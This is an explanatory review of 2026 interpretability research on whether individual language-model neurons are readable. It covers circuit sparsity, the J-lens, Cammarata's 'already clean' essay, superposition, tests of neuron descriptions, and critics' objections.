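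A small circuit may still be hard to read, since each of the 200 neurons could respond to dozens of other things. Choosing between two verb forms is also a narrow task. Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied prediction in general, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few small MLP blocks called experts. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

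To see whether this holds for other models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. Seventeen of them were dense models, which send every token through the same neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the models grew much faster than the share fell:

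| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons for "is" and "are", because preserving one difference between two logits takes far fewer neurons than preserving the model's predictions on all kinds of text. A few hundred neurons may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a year comes next, but accounting for everything the largest Gemma model does at one token would require considering 286,000.

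The post by inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Goodfire left one expert untouched because it processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. This check didn't include Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

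### From what activates a neuron to what it adds

All four of the 2026 works in favour of neurons focus more on a neuron's effects than earlier studies did. Llama's "John" neuron shows why. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it always adds the same word, so later layers can use its output without information about which subject activated it.

Shone and Dunlap, who did their work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used this approach to answer three standard objections to neurons:

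| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| a neuron is active on unrelated inputs | it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled |
| the way a model represents a concept changes between layers | a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers |
| facts are spread over many neurons | most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact |

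They tested these answers by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. The 1% is a share of cases, not neurons, and covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are active on only one kind of text.

The first answer also depends on how one reads a neuron's output vector. For neurons in earlier layers, where multiplying this vector by the logit matrix $W_U$ alone is less reliable, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. In simplified form, it inserts one more matrix:

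$$\ell = W_U\, \bar{J}\, v_i$$

The matrix $\bar{J}$ describes how a small change at the neuron's layer affects the later state, averaged over many tokens. This average can be misleading, because some positions contribute very noisy values, according to Anthropic's research notes from October 2026. The notes also report that an improved version of the lens mostly discards these values. The lens describes every vector by the words it makes more likely, so it is well suited to "John" but may reveal little about a neuron that helps count the characters in a line.

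Knowing a neuron's output isn't enough to tell what it tracks, either. If the "John" neuron is active, an observer can infer that "John" has become more likely, but not whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. To claim that a unit tracks dates, one still has to know when it is active and when it isn't.

For some practical purposes, it helps to consider both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

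### Does each neuron have one job?

The most widely discussed argument for interpreting single neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to establish the opposite view. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

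Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image network that provided much of the early evidence for superposition. In one well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers, including Cammarata, thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. A stored feature is useful only if something can read it, so if Cammarata is right, the circuit doesn't show superposition.

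Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a coarser category, such as cars in general instead of one type of car. If superposition explained that network, neurons in the smaller versions should have covered more unrelated concepts, so this result is strong evidence against that account. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more rare names and facts.

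Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a stream with 4,096 entries, or 112 neurons for each entry. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Linsefors also points to a method that divides a model's weights into components and produces fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

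If features overlap slightly in the stream, every neuron will pick up a little of many unrelated ones. That would fit Tigges and colleagues' finding that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Cammarata's 90% also depends on how much weight is given to weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

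The estimate depends even more on what counts as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron detects grows by small steps during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Observing these steps gives good evidence that the things this neuron detects are related. But someone who sees only the trained neuron could probably connect almost any two contexts through a chain of associations.

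As a control, researchers could mix the contexts of two different neurons and ask judges, who don't know which sets are mixed, whether the contexts share a function. If the judges often said yes, the 90% figure would mean much less. People can make this mistake, since the annotators in the BERT study saw patterns in many random sets of sentences.

To rely less on whether texts seem similar, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons cause each strong activation and which later neurons it affects. They then group activations with similar connections into modes, each corresponding to one role in the network. Most neurons have a single mode or one with by far the largest effect, and the rest have only a few modes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their "Colorado" neuron, which has an occasional "Tornado" mode, may be one.

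### Can a description predict the neuron?

A short label is worth little if it doesn't predict new activations, as the descriptions written by GPT-4 showed. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, then tested the descriptions in three main ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| use the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
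| replace the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description | recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation |
| write new text from the description to activate the neuron | higher activations than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is easier than it sounds because random text rarely contains a four-digit year. The description "four-digit years" could do well even for a neuron that responds only to years before 2000. A harder test would compare passages containing 1959 with passages containing 2003. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that most passages the description selects in ordinary text will activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the description correctly classifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. It would select 95 active passages and 495 inactive ones, so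 only 16% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

The second test is more demanding because the description has to supply usable values token by token. Unlike a correlation, it also measures the effect on the model's predictions. But the 73% applies to strong activations, and it is a percentage of the most damage a replacement could repair, not of the total damage.

Someone who had misunderstood a neuron would be unlikely to write text that activates it more strongly than any of 10 billion tokens does. But this test can't show what the description of the neuron leaves out. The imaginary unit that was active on dates and on many other tokens would pass easily, because a paragraph full of dates would activate it very strongly.

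The texts used to produce such results also affect how readable neurons seem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most needed when a model processes something new, so Goodfire's evidence should cover unusual text. The post proposes gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

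The objection has some force because a neuron can look simple within one corpus and quite different in another, as BERT's unit 221 did. The synthesised texts are only a partial answer. They activate a neuron more strongly than the corpus does, but they follow a description the agents had already written. A position neuron whose description fits Wikipedia text well might behave differently on a prompt full of random symbols, and finding out would require testing such prompts.

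### Readable neurons and an understood model

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly dispute how much would follow if neurons were readable. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processing, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

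Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron mainly does without knowing how the neurons work together. For example, the neurons that add 36 and 59 follow partial rules, none of which gives the answer alone. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so there are about 205 million possible connections between neurons in one layer and the next.

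Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. He also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published measurements that give more support to the hunch Potts criticised. Their results address whether neurons have describable roles, but not Potts's other point about the underlying problems.

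The alternatives to neurons aren't necessarily better units. Many of them assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving further in that direction adds more of the same concept. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produce one task but, when added together, produce a third task unrelated to either.

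Hewitt searched for vectors with this behaviour, so the experiments don't show how common it is. They still matter for neurons, because a neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strength. If later layers treat a small amount of the vector differently from a large amount, a single description of the neuron's effect will be wrong for part of its range. An experimenter who overwrites the activation of a supposed year neuron should therefore try several values, including those it takes on ordinary text. Testing only an extreme value could make years appear for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's normal role.
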